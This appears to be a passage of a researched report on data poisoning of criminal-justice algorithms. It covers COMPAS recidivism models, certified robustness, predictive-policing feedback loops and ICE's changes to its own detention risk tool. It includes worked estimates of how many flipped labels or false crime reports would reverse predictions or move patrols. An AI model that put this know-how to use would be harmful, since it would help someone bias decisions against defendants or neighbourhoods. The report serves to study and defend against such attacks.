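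Both versions of the attack widened the gap between the groups, with a smaller effect on accuracy. A standard poisoning attack, designed only to reduce accuracy, changed the gap much less. The white-box attack kept widening the gap as the number of bad records grew. The black-box attack became erratic once the bad records passed about 20%, and it sometimes cut accuracy enough that a developer could easily notice. If half of the 6,167 records went into training, as in the paper's tests on synthetic data, 20% would be about 600 records. The paper presents these results as graphs, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

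In the paper, a "positive" prediction is the favourable one, that the person will not be rearrested, whereas in criminal justice it usually means that the person was flagged as high risk. The attacks raised the paper's false negatives (false positives in the usual criminal justice sense) in the unprivileged group. These were people who were predicted to reoffend but did not. In the privileged group, the attacks raised the paper's false positives (usually called false negatives), people who were predicted not to reoffend but did.

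The researchers designed the bad records to work against logistic regression. The same records also strongly affected support vector machines and naive Bayes, two other common types of model. They had less effect on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and on random forests, which combine many such trees. An attack designed for trees might affect these models more.

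### Why fairness constraints can make poisoning easier

A developer who worries about unequal treatment can train the model under a rule that limits it. One common rule, equalised odds, requires the model to be wrong equally often for each racial group, both among people who go on to reoffend and among those who don't. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that models trained under this rule were easier to poison than models trained without it.

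The adversary has two fairly realistic powers. In adversarial sampling, he chooses which real records to add to the training data but cannot change them. In adversarial labelling, he can also flip their outcomes. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean test data under the most damaging attack of each kind. Each attack adds about 211 records to the 2,111 clean training records, an increase of 10%.

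| Largest gap in error rates allowed in training | No attack | Chosen records added | Chosen records added, some with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 percentage points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| 1 percentage point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| None | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Always predicting the more common outcome would be about 61% accurate on this data, so the attacks eliminated most of the strictest models' advantage over that baseline. Adding 10% of records at random did far less harm, lowering accuracy only to 89.2% with a limit of 1 percentage point.

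The weakness comes from small groups. The most effective attack added most of its records to the smallest subgroup, people from the smaller racial group who had that group's rarer outcome. This subgroup made up about 7% of the clean training data, or roughly 150 people, so 211 extra records could more than double it. Without a fairness rule, the model misclassified almost all of the added records, and they had limited influence on its weights. Under the rule, the error rate in that subgroup counts as much as the rate in a group several times its size. The software therefore had to fit some of the added records, which made the model misclassify more of the genuine ones. The larger racial group lost the most accuracy.

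The attack also defeated the purpose of the fairness rule. For the model with a limit of 1 percentage point, the attack raised the gap in error rates on new data from 6 points to 37. The model without a fairness rule had a gap of 26 points under attack.

The accuracy figures are far higher than a recidivism model achieves in practice, because Chang and colleagues first removed the 40% of records that were hardest to predict. A logistic regression on all 5,278 records was 66.6% accurate. They then put the removed records into the pool from which the adversary could choose, where they made up four-fifths of the total. The model was therefore trained and tested on people who behaved predictably, while the adversary could choose from many who didn't. The experiment is better evidence that fairness rules add a weakness than it is a measure of how many points of accuracy a real model would lose.

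A follow-up paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021), let the adversary also alter features and choose how much to target accuracy and how much to target fairness. The starting accuracy of about 95% suggests that the paper used similarly cleaned data. Against a model with a limit of 5 percentage points, the strongest attack lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 77.3%, while the earlier sampling method lowered it to 81.0%. One attack aimed only at fairness raised the gap in error rates from 8 points to 21 but lowered accuracy by just 5. That attack would worry a court more, since a routine accuracy check is less likely to reveal it.

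### Proving that a prediction cannot change

Each of these experiments measures what a particular attack achieved, and a better attack might achieve more. Certified robustness instead gives a mathematical guarantee that one person's prediction would stay the same whatever changes an adversary made, up to a fixed limit.

For one type of model, the calculation is surprisingly simple. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, studied models fitted by least squares, a method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. Such a model's prediction for a new person is a weighted sum of all the labels in the training data:

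prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if police rearrested that person in the training data and 0 if they didn't. Each z is that person's influence on the new prediction, and it depends only on features. In matrix form, z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the table of training features and x holds the new person's features. Flipping a person's label changes the prediction by exactly that person's z, so the worst attack flips the labels that push the prediction furthest in the direction the attacker wants.

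Suppose a defendant has a prediction of 0.54 and the cut-off for high risk is 0.50. The three flips that would lower his prediction most would lower it by 0.020, 0.015 and 0.010. The first two bring it down to 0.505, which is still high risk, and the third brings it to 0.495. His prediction is therefore certified against any two flips but not against three.

Meyer and colleagues trained their models on 4,936 Broward County records, so 1% of the labels is about 49 people. The table shows the share of test predictions they could certify. The models in the last two columns have weights kept closer to zero, which makes them slightly less accurate but less dependent on individual records.

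| Labels an adversary may flip | Most accurate model | Half a point less accurate | One point less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 12) | 91.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.5% (about 25) | 85.2% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| 1% (about 49) | 72.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2% (about 99) | 46.6% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| 3% (about 148) | 31.9% | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 247) | 6.7% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

This certificate is exact, so if the method can't certify a prediction, some permitted set of flips would reverse it. But the 27.2% of predictions that can't be certified at 49 flips in the most accurate model would not all change together, because the 49 labels that matter most for one defendant may hardly matter for another. To find the labels that matter most for a particular defendant, an adversary would need the whole training set and that defendant's features. Nobody has carried out such an attack on a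 court. The certificate covers changed labels but not invented records, and it doesn't apply to logistic regression or to models trained under a fairness rule.

Results for decision trees look much worse, partly because of the method. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) trained a tree with a single split on 4,629 records, and it was right 64% of the time. They could prove that 71.5% of its predictions would not change if about 5 labels were flipped. That share fell to 47.8% for about 9 flipped labels and to only 3.0% for 46 (1% of the records).

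The method calculates the range of results that flipped labels could produce. Suppose 1,000 people in the training data give the same answer to the tree's question, and police rearrested 540 of them. By flipping 46 labels, an adversary could move that share anywhere from 49.4% to 58.6%, which crosses 50%, so the method can't certify the prediction. If police had rearrested 600, the range would be 55.4% to 64.6% and the prediction would be safe, provided the tree still used the same question. Since flipped labels can also change which question the software picks, the method covers all the possibilities together, including some combinations that could never occur.

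The certificate for trees is therefore conservative. It guarantees that certified predictions are stable, but uncertified ones may be stable too. When the researchers tried random changes to the data, some changes reversed predictions, but many predictions were neither certified nor reversed. The 3% figure is compatible with the finding by Solans and colleagues that poisoning affected trees less. Solans and colleagues measured how one attack, designed for another type of model, affected groups, while the certificate allows for the worst possible attack on each individual.

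### Who has the least stable predictions?

Both methods certified fewer predictions for Black defendants than for white defendants when more labels could be flipped. With the linear model, the rates were almost equal when 1% of labels could be flipped, at 71.9% for Black defendants and 73.0% for white defendants. They fell to 40.3% and 56.6% at 2% of labels, and to 1.3% and 17.7% at 5%. More data on a group doesn't solve this by itself, because Black people were already the largest group in the data. When Meyer and colleagues trained on equal numbers of Black and white people, the rate for white people rose and the rate for Black people stayed the same.

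With the decision tree and about 19 flipped training labels, Meyer and colleagues could certify that 50.4% of predictions for white women and 38.8% for white men would not change, but they could certify none for Black people. They also found more reversals among Black people in random tests, so the method's conservatism probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The tree's split separated reoffenders from others less cleanly among Black defendants than among white women, which left predictions for Black defendants closer to the cut-off.

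Smaller datasets are also more vulnerable. When 0.5% of the labels could be wrong, the linear method certified 81.5% of predictions using the full data but only 49.8% using a random fifth of it, where 0.5% is about five people. A small county that trained a model on its own thousand cases could therefore face a larger risk from a few wrong labels than a state with a large database.

These wrong outcomes can also occur without an adversary. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) use the same mathematics to study what a model would have predicted if its data had been correct. Recidivism labels contain errors because "not rearrested" includes people who committed crimes and were never caught. The paper suggests several responses to an unstable prediction, such as passing the case to a person, declining to use the model, or giving the individual the most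 favourable result in the possible range. A court with limited places for supervised release would find the last option hard to apply to everyone.

The result also depends on which labels might be wrong. In the decision-tree study, the researchers considered the possibility that racism had inflated the number of recorded rearrests of Black people, and allowed only those labels to change. The share of certified predictions at 1% rose from 3.0% to 24.2%. A court that knows where label errors are likely can therefore get a more useful answer than one that must allow for errors anywhere.

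### Training on data that may be poisoned

A developer can also try to find and remove the bad records. Ordinary methods look for records that are unusual among those with the same outcome. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, found that attacks on fairness can escape these methods, because the bad records look normal for their outcome and stand out only within their racial group.

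Their defence, Robust Fair Classification, divides the training data by group and outcome. In each subgroup, it finds the direction in which the records vary most and flags roughly the most extreme tenth on either side. It removes one flagged set at a time, retrains the model and checks accuracy and fairness on a clean set of records. Then it permanently drops the set whose removal helped most and repeats the process.

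Xu and colleagues tested five optimised attacks on COMPAS data, each with bad records equal to 10% and then 15% of the clean data. The defended model was more accurate than the undefended one in eight of the ten tests, equally accurate in one and less accurate in one. Accuracy averaged 66.3% with the defence and 65.1% without it, and the biggest improvement was 3.7 percentage points. An older general-purpose defence called SEVER sometimes lowered accuracy, in one test to 58.5%, compared with 66.5% for the undefended model.

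The undefended model scored 65.6% before any attack, and the attacks lowered that by only half a point on average, far less than the 20-point falls in the work by Chang and colleagues. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Xu and colleagues used different attacks and a looser fairness rule, and they used untampered records to choose the best version even of the undefended model. But they also kept the people who were hard to predict, so much of the larger fall on the cleaned data probably came from the cleaning.

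The defence relies on clean records for its checks, which a court may not have. If an employee had altered outcomes in the court's database, and the developer drew both the training and the checking records from it, both sets would contain the alterations. Removing unusual people's records can also make the model worse, because some of those records are genuine. For example, a woman of 60 may be arrested again after a single old conviction.

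### Errors in the ProPublica data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one county's data, which contain a serious mistake unrelated to any attack. The economist Matias Barenstein reported it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). To measure reoffending over two years, ProPublica kept people who had not reoffended only if two full years had passed since their assessment, but it didn't apply this rule to people who had reoffended, so it kept too many of them. The two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% in ProPublica's file and 36.2% after Barenstein's correction.

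Those figures imply about 1,000 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people. That equals about 16% of the remaining records, more than the 10% Chang and colleagues used for their accuracy figures but less than the 20% they also tested. The mistake resembles adversarial sampling because the individual records are genuine but the selection is wrong. Barenstein found that the mistake had little effect on false positive and false negative rates, although it clearly inflated the reoffending rate. A model trained on the file would tend to overestimate everyone's risk.

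Chang and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels for Black and white defendants. They describe 60.2% of their 5,278 Black and white defendants as white, but in the version of the data that Meyer and colleagues used, 51.4% of all defendants are Black and 34.2% are white. Swapped labels would not affect Chang and colleagues' accuracy figures, but a reader who wanted to know which group the attack harmed most would get the wrong answer.

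The experiments also treat the original dataset as "clean" and measure how far the bad records move the model from that starting point, but this dataset already contained errors. Those errors matter more for estimating how an attack would change a real court's predictions than for comparing two models on the same records.

### Could someone do this to a court's tool?

An adversary would have to change the data before the developer trained the model, and many courts use tools trained long ago. Changing 49 outcomes in a court database today would not affect the PSA or COMPAS until somebody recalculated their weights or norms. Even then, a small change might disappear when weights are rounded to whole points. If poisoning raised a factor's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, the factor would still count for 1 point. If it raised the weight from 1.4 to 1.6, the factor would count for 2 points instead of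 1 for every defendant who had it.

The two-year outcome adds another delay, because an arrest record created this month can't become a finished training example until two years have passed. Poisoning therefore can't help a defendant who needs a lower score at next week's hearing. It would be more useful to someone who has access to the data and a lasting interest in how a tool scores a whole class of people. A vendor's employee or an agency analyst fits that description better than an outsider.

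Such an insider may not need to falsify any records. Solans and colleagues give the example of a developer who samples the training data in a way that biases a recidivism tool against one group. The developer could leave out one county, start in a different year or drop cases with missing entries, all of which developers also do for good reasons. An outside reviewer would find it hard to tell a dishonest choice from a poor one unless the developer had recorded the reasons at the time.

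Flipped labels are easier to check. A developer who compared 300 randomly chosen outcomes out of 4,936 with the original court records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 49 false labels. But a mismatch could also be a clerical error, so finding one would only be a reason to check more. The comparison also works only if the adversary changed the training file and not the court's records. If a police officer had falsified the original arrest report, the training file would match it.

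## Can false crime reports change where police are sent?

False crime reports can change where police are sent much faster than false court records can change a recidivism model, because some place-based software takes in new reports every shift. With the best-known forecasting formula, though, a report's effect starts to fade immediately. The effect lasts only if someone keeps making false reports, or if the patrols sent in response find enough crime to keep the forecast high.

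### How one report changes the forecast

The formula is a self-exciting point process published by the founders of PredPol, the company behind the earthquake-inspired software. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For each box on the map, it estimates how many crimes to expect per day:

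rate = μ + sum of θω × exp(−ω × age of each recorded crime)

μ is the background rate, the number of crimes per day the box would have if no crime ever led to another. θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow from each crime. ω controls how quickly that effect fades, and the age of a crime is the number of days since it happened. A new report adds θω to the rate at once, and its contribution then shrinks by the same proportion every day.

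In this invented example, θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.2 per day, so each new report adds 0.1. A quiet block has a background rate of 0.05, and someone made two false reports about it yesterday. A busier block has a background rate of 0.15 and had one real crime three days ago. Police can patrol only one of them.

| | Quiet block, two false reports | Busier block, one real crime |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.214 | 0.205 |
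| One day later | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| One week later | 0.090 | 0.164 |

The false reports send a patrol to the quiet block today, but by tomorrow the busier block ranks higher again. A single false report would have raised the quiet block's figure only to 0.132, which is not enough to bring a patrol even today.

Keeping the patrol on the quiet block would take many more reports. Over a long period, real crime would result in an average rate of 0.30 for the busier block and 0.10 for the quiet one. Each false report adds a total of 0.5 to the forecast, spread over the following days, so closing the gap of 0.20 would take about 0.4 false reports a day, or 12 a month, for as long as someone wanted the patrol there.

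This calculation keeps μ, θ and ω fixed, but the software regularly re-estimates them from past records. A long campaign of false reports would therefore also raise the quiet block's background rate. That increase would fade much more slowly, because PredPol recommended using two to five years of data.

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and a co-founder of PredPol, measured this effect in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018). He simulated 620 crimes in one place, added between 2% and 20% more at random times, and estimated the formula again. The background rate rose and θ fell, because the randomly timed crimes made the real clusters less distinct. Below 5%, or 31 extra crimes, he could not distinguish the effect from ordinary variation. When he removed crimes instead, most effects stayed within ordinary variation until about 20% were gone.

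Brantingham studied biased recording by police officers and warned that clustered changes might have different effects. An adversary could time false reports to form such clusters, so the 5% figure is not a safe limit.

The effect of a false report also depends on where the place ranks in the forecast. If police patrol the 20 boxes with the highest forecasts, a small increase in the forecast for the 21st box can move it onto the patrol list in place of the 20th. Extra reports in the top box don't change where police go because they already patrol it. Brantingham points out that boxes near the cut-off also move on and off the list through normal variation in crime, so a police analyst who saw a new one would have little reason to suspect a false report.

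### Laboratory attacks on crime-forecasting models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process* (2022), Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler attacked newer versions of these models, which use a neural network in place of the fixed formula. Mohler co-founded the company PredPol and was one of its directors, according to a disclosure in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler.

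The researchers tested two neural networks on three kinds of simulated data, each with 100,000 event times. They tried eight attacks, six of which shift the times of existing events, using the network's internals to find the shifts that increase its error most. They set the size of the change to 0.1, roughly a tenth of the usual gap between events.

The other two attacks delete the first event in a sequence and insert a false one. One uses the network's internals to improve the timing of the false event. The second, called time manipulation, picks a random time, so it needs no knowledge of the model. Khorshidi and colleagues included it because someone could report a fake crime to mislead a forecast.

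An attack that shifts events in ten small steps damaged the predictions most overall. The damage was statistically significant at 0.1, although the researchers say a strong effect requires larger changes. Average error in the predicted times, a common measure of accuracy, was the least useful for detecting the damage, so a police force that checked only this measure could miss an attack.

The random false event had the largest effect on the estimated parameters. For one network, it more than doubled the background rate implied by the predictions, cut the number of follow-on events per event from 0.88 to 0.73, and made their effect fade about six times as fast. For the other network, it raised the background rate by about 17%. The attack that shifted events in small steps changed the background rate by less than 7% for either network. Random false events had a similar effect in Brantingham's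 simulation, where they also looked like background crime and weakened the apparent clusters.

None of this shows that a false report would move a patrol, because the models predict when the next event will happen and don't include location. Khorshidi and colleagues ran the attacks on the simulated data. They used real crime reports from Chicago only to test how models trained on data from 2016 to 2018 coped with the sudden changes of the pandemic in 2020. Research on such attacks has continued, for example in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2025), which deals with models where each event also has a type.

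### How patrols can create the data that justify more patrols

A false report could have a longer-lasting effect if the patrol it attracts finds real offences. Officers record what they see, the software adds those records to its data, and the crime forecast for that place rises again. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and it can happen without any adversary.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those extra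 crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted that a growing share of crime would happen in the places it was already targeting. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions made for a real police force.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why predictive policing can keep sending officers back to the same area. It uses an urn in which red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, that area gets another ball, which makes a return visit more likely. The area without an officer can't gain a ball that day, even if crimes happen there.

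In the urn model, if an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, almost all patrols eventually go to B. A fair division, in proportion to those chances, would give B about 52%. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random, with probabilities that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

Suppose two equally safe areas, A and B, start with 10 recorded crimes each, and someone adds 10 false ones to A. A now has 20 recorded crimes to B's 10, so on average it will permanently receive two-thirds of the patrols. The effect of the false records doesn't fade, because officers keep finding real crime in the area where they spend most of their time.

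Crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback loop because people can report them no matter where officers are sent. For Oakland's two busiest areas for drug crime, a fair split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. If the urn model uses only crimes that officers discover, it eventually sends 100% there. If public reports have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%. That small error depends on the generous assumption that the public reports crime at its true rate everywhere.

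The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's algorithm. The results varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split. The algorithm still seemed susceptible to runaway feedback even when the data included many public reports.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) found in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that a feedback loop could start from random data. They scattered crimes evenly over a grid of 1,600 squares and assumed that police would record more of the crimes in squares with high forecasts. A few squares had more crime than usual by chance, which attracted police, who then recorded more crime there. The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the grid had separated into heavily policed squares and the rest, although real crime was still random.

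When the researchers removed the records that police patrols generated, the algorithm correctly treated the crime as random. The squares also stayed together when the public reported a larger share of crime and patrols added fewer records. Chapman and colleagues attribute the loops to the choice of model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, noting that removing the patrol records changed the data but not the model. On that evidence, a police force that wants to prevent a loop should first check which records it feeds into the software.

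Semsar and colleagues also found loops in ordinary hot spot policing, where police map recent crime and patrol the densest areas. In their 300-day simulation of Baltimore, the loop in some cases sent more police to white neighbourhoods. Replacing the forecasting software with a simple map would therefore not remove the problem. It could even prolong the effect of a false report, because a map of the past month's crime counts the report fully for the whole month, while the formula in the worked example halves its effect every three and a half days.

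### When would a loop amplify a false report?

If the quiet block with two false reports gets today's patrol, officers might record one real minor offence there today and another every second day. A week later, the block's rate would then be 0.289 instead of 0.090, well above the busier block's 0.164. The false reports would account for only 0.040 of that rate, but they would have brought in the officers whose records supply most of the rest.

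If the software excludes crimes that officers discover, the rate falls to 0.090 and the patrol leaves. The rate also falls if the officers find nothing. If their presence prevents crime, as hot spot policing intends, real reports from the block may also drop.

For many types of crime, little of the data comes from what police discover themselves. Victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and about 6% come from officers at the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Burglary victims usually call the police, but people who use drugs at home rarely report it, so a forecast of drug crime is much more exposed to a feedback loop than a forecast of burglary.

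Field trials also suggest that the strength of the feedback loop varies. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot spot patrols produced four arrests. Patrols like those would add almost nothing to the data. In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found that officers made about twice as many arrests in boxes chosen by the algorithm as in boxes chosen by human analysts, but the difference disappeared or reversed after the researchers adjusted for the amount of crime. The extra arrests could not feed the loop directly because the algorithm's input was reported crimes, not arrests.

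Critics of Lum and Isaac argued that the Oakland result did not apply to PredPol's product, because the company said it excluded arrests and drug crimes from its forecasts. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that crime reporting rates also differ from place to place. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop might be possible with reported crime, but say it would favour places where people call the police.

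Akpinar and colleagues used a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, to measure how unequal crime reporting affects forecasts. They compared the 50 squares with the highest forecasts (the predicted hot spots) to the 50 with the most crime (the actual ones). In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime in half a year, but only 13% of victims reported it, and there were about a fifth as many predicted hot spots as actual ones. In Kennedy, fewer people were victims (13%) but more of them reported it (28%), and there were 26% more predicted hot spots than actual ones. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot.

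The simulation gives a rough idea of how many false reports an adversary would need, although it included neither false reports nor a feedback loop. Usaquén has about 500,000 people. If each victim suffered one crime, matching Kennedy's reporting rate would take roughly 13,500 extra reports in six months, or 74 a day. Moving a whole district would therefore require a large organised campaign, while two reports were enough to move a single block in the worked example.

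Excluding crimes that officers discover would stop the feedback loop, but the forecast would then depend entirely on reports from the public. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding only some of these crimes, in proportion to the time police spend in each area. If police spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the software should randomly discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought forecasts close to the true crime rates. However, the method doesn't filter out false calls from the public, because it keeps all public reports and treats them as accurate.

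### Why would anyone want to move a patrol?

False reports about one area could draw police away from a crime planned in another, because police can patrol only a limited number of forecast boxes and each new one displaces another. Other people might file false reports to bring more police to an area, perhaps to protect their own street, drive away people they dislike or cause trouble for a rival business. A place-based forecast contains no names, but a box around one house or shop can still bring officers to a particular person's door, and an unjustified stop can harm that person.

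A hoax emergency call is a more direct way to draw police away for an hour, since it can bring officers to the wrong place within minutes regardless of the forecast. Manipulating the forecast would be more useful to someone who wants a change that lasts for weeks, but even then the effect may be limited. In the Los Angeles trial, supervisors encouraged officers to visit the forecast boxes when they had time to spare, so moving a box would mainly have changed where officers spent that time.

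The adversary would also struggle to tell whether the false reports had worked. Police don't normally publish their forecasts, although PredPol's have leaked, and a patrol car on the street might be there for another reason.

Unreported crimes can also affect a forecast. A gang that frightens people out of calling the police removes real crimes from the data and may lower the forecast for its own territory. Police officers who misrecord crimes can have the same effect. Brantingham's simulation suggests that suppression has to affect a large share of crimes before it stands out from normal variation. However, intimidation can stop reports across a whole neighbourhood, while a hoaxer has to make every false call.

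None of the studies described here measured how many hoax calls end up in the data used to make a forecast. Even a reliable count of hoax emergency calls would not show this. A call about an invented shooting may bring armed officers to a house, but it should not be recorded as a shooting once they find that nothing happened. A false report of a stolen bicycle gets much less attention and may be more likely to stay in the data. A police force could estimate the number of false reports by checking a random sample of those its software used, though it would still miss lies that nobody could disprove.

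### Confirming reports and limiting each source

The simplest defence is to leave a report out of the forecast until someone has confirmed it. Police already do some of this. Brantingham explains that officers generally fix the time, place and type of a crime in the record when they verify it. In Brantingham's example, a caller reported a robbery at 1249 South Grand Avenue, but officers found it had happened at number 1251. Software that uses these verified records is harder to fool than software that uses raw calls.

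Confirming reports takes time, and the forecast depends on recent crime. In the worked example, a real report loses 45% of its effect in three days, so waiting three days to count it would discard much of its information. The police could instead count unconfirmed reports at half weight. That would reduce the quiet block's rate today from 0.214 to 0.132 and keep the patrol in the busier block, provided the real crime there had already been confirmed.

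Officers may also believe some people more readily than others. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes research in Kensington, where police were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from white working-class residents. A strict confirmation rule could remove false reports from the forecast but also make it less accurate for people the police tend to doubt.

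Another defence is to limit how much one source can contribute, for example by counting only one report per caller each week. If the same person made both false reports in the worked example, this would also reduce the rate to 0.132. But the limit would fail if two people cooperated or one person used several phones. It would also give less weight to honest repeat victims, such as a shopkeeper burgled three times in a month, even though the formula is meant to detect repeat crime.

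Network security has a similar problem, because organisations share alerts about hostile internet addresses to predict future attacks, and a malicious member can submit false ones. *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009) tested fake reports at levels from 1% to 15% and found that combining several prediction methods made the system more robust. Some of the methods looked for similar alerts from different members at about the same time, so isolated false alerts had little effect on them. A police force could give more weight to reports supported by an independent witness, camera footage or an insurance claim, although many real victims have no such support.

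Software can also look for areas with unusual patterns of reports. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reports with those of similar areas. This might draw attention to a campaign of false reports, but an area can also stand out because residents distrust the police or because crime has actually changed. According to the paper, an unusual pattern does not establish how much crime goes unreported. Individual reports from a flagged area should therefore be checked before any are deleted.

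### Randomised patrols

Police can also make patrols partly random. If they always go to the block with the highest forecast, the two false reports in the worked example raise the quiet block's chance of a patrol from 0% to 100%. If they instead choose between the blocks at random, in proportion to the forecasts, the false reports raise that chance from 20% to 51%, so someone filing them can't be sure of changing where the patrol goes.

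Random patrols also produce better data. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random area each day would eventually learn the correct crime rates, because the forecast would no longer determine where the officer could find crime. A police force could make a small share of its patrols random and compare what those officers find with the forecast. The drawback is that some patrols would go to places with little crime.

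The theory of how to randomise comes from security games, which model a defender who has too few patrols to protect every target and an attacker who watches before choosing one. For each target, the attacker's expected gain is:

gain = x × penalty if caught + (1 − x) × reward if not caught

Here x is the chance that a patrol is protecting the target. Suppose there is one patrol for two shops. A burglar would gain 10 from the first shop or 4 from the second, and would lose 5 if caught at either. If the patrol protects the first shop on 62.5% of nights and the second on 37.5%, the burglar's expected gain is 0.625 at both. Even if he learned these percentages by watching for months, he would have no reason to prefer either shop. If the patrol always stayed at the first shop, he could gain 4 at the second with no risk of being caught.

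Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes several real uses of this approach. At Los Angeles International Airport, ARMOR produced schedules that outperformed human-designed ones. The US Coast Guard used PROTECT for port patrols, which then covered targets more consistently and visited valuable ones more often. Rangers in Uganda and Malaysia used PAWS against poachers, and a later method that allowed for uncertainty in the data increased detection of poaching by 30% in tests.

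These results concern coverage and detection, and they don't show how well random patrols would limit the damage from false crime reports. Security games can also be poisoned, because the defender often learns the attacker's preferences from past attacks. In the example, a burglar could rob only the second shop for several months so that police would overestimate its appeal and move patrols there, then switch to the first. Kinsey describes research in which attackers gain from this kind of deception, along with defences in which the defender works out the range of ways an attacker might really behave and plans for the worst case. Those defences reduced the attackers' advantage in simulated games, where the researchers knew the rewards and penalties exactly. A police force would have to estimate those rewards and penalties, partly from crime reports that might be false.

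## What manipulation has actually been documented?

In the best-documented manipulation of a risk tool, US immigration officials repeatedly rewrote the rules of their own agency's software for advising whom to detain, until it could no longer recommend release. They made these changes between 2012 and 2017. Police officers have also falsified records and misclassified crimes, but there is much less evidence that the false data reached a predictive system. Intruders have broken into court computer systems, but the known harm is mostly the exposure of confidential documents.

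### How immigration officials changed their own risk tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began testing the Risk Classification Assessment in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The tool's stated purpose was to estimate whether an arrested migrant would endanger the public or abscond. It guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

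The scoring rules became public because a group of academics sued for them. DHS first replied that it had no records on how the tool calculated risk. After two years of appeals, litigation and negotiation, it agreed to release the rules, training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) used these documents to reconstruct the scoring method. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights, but received none.

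An ICE officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. It then calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mainly from the person's criminal record. The flight risk score rises with signs that the person might abscond and falls with ties such as a family or a settled address. The software converts each score to low, medium or high, and the combination determines one of four outputs:

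- release
- detention with bond, a sum the person can pay to leave
- detention without bond
- "supervisor to determine", which makes no recommendation

A supervisor makes the final decision in every case.

DHS changed the points for each fact, the cut-offs between risk levels and the recommendation for each combination. The table shows the recommendations for people who had no special vulnerability or previous deportation order and whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

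| Public safety risk | Flight risk | July 2012 to January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
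| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

In the first version, none of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. By February 2015, five did, and the outputs no longer included bond.

The cut-off for "high" public safety risk also fell, from 12 points in the first version to 9 in January 2014, so a person with 10 points went from medium to high risk with the same record. The cut-off for "medium" fell from 5 points to 4. At the same time, DHS raised possession of drugs other than marijuana from low to moderate severity, which doubled the points for a recent conviction from 2 to 4. Someone with one such recent conviction and no other record therefore went from low to medium risk.

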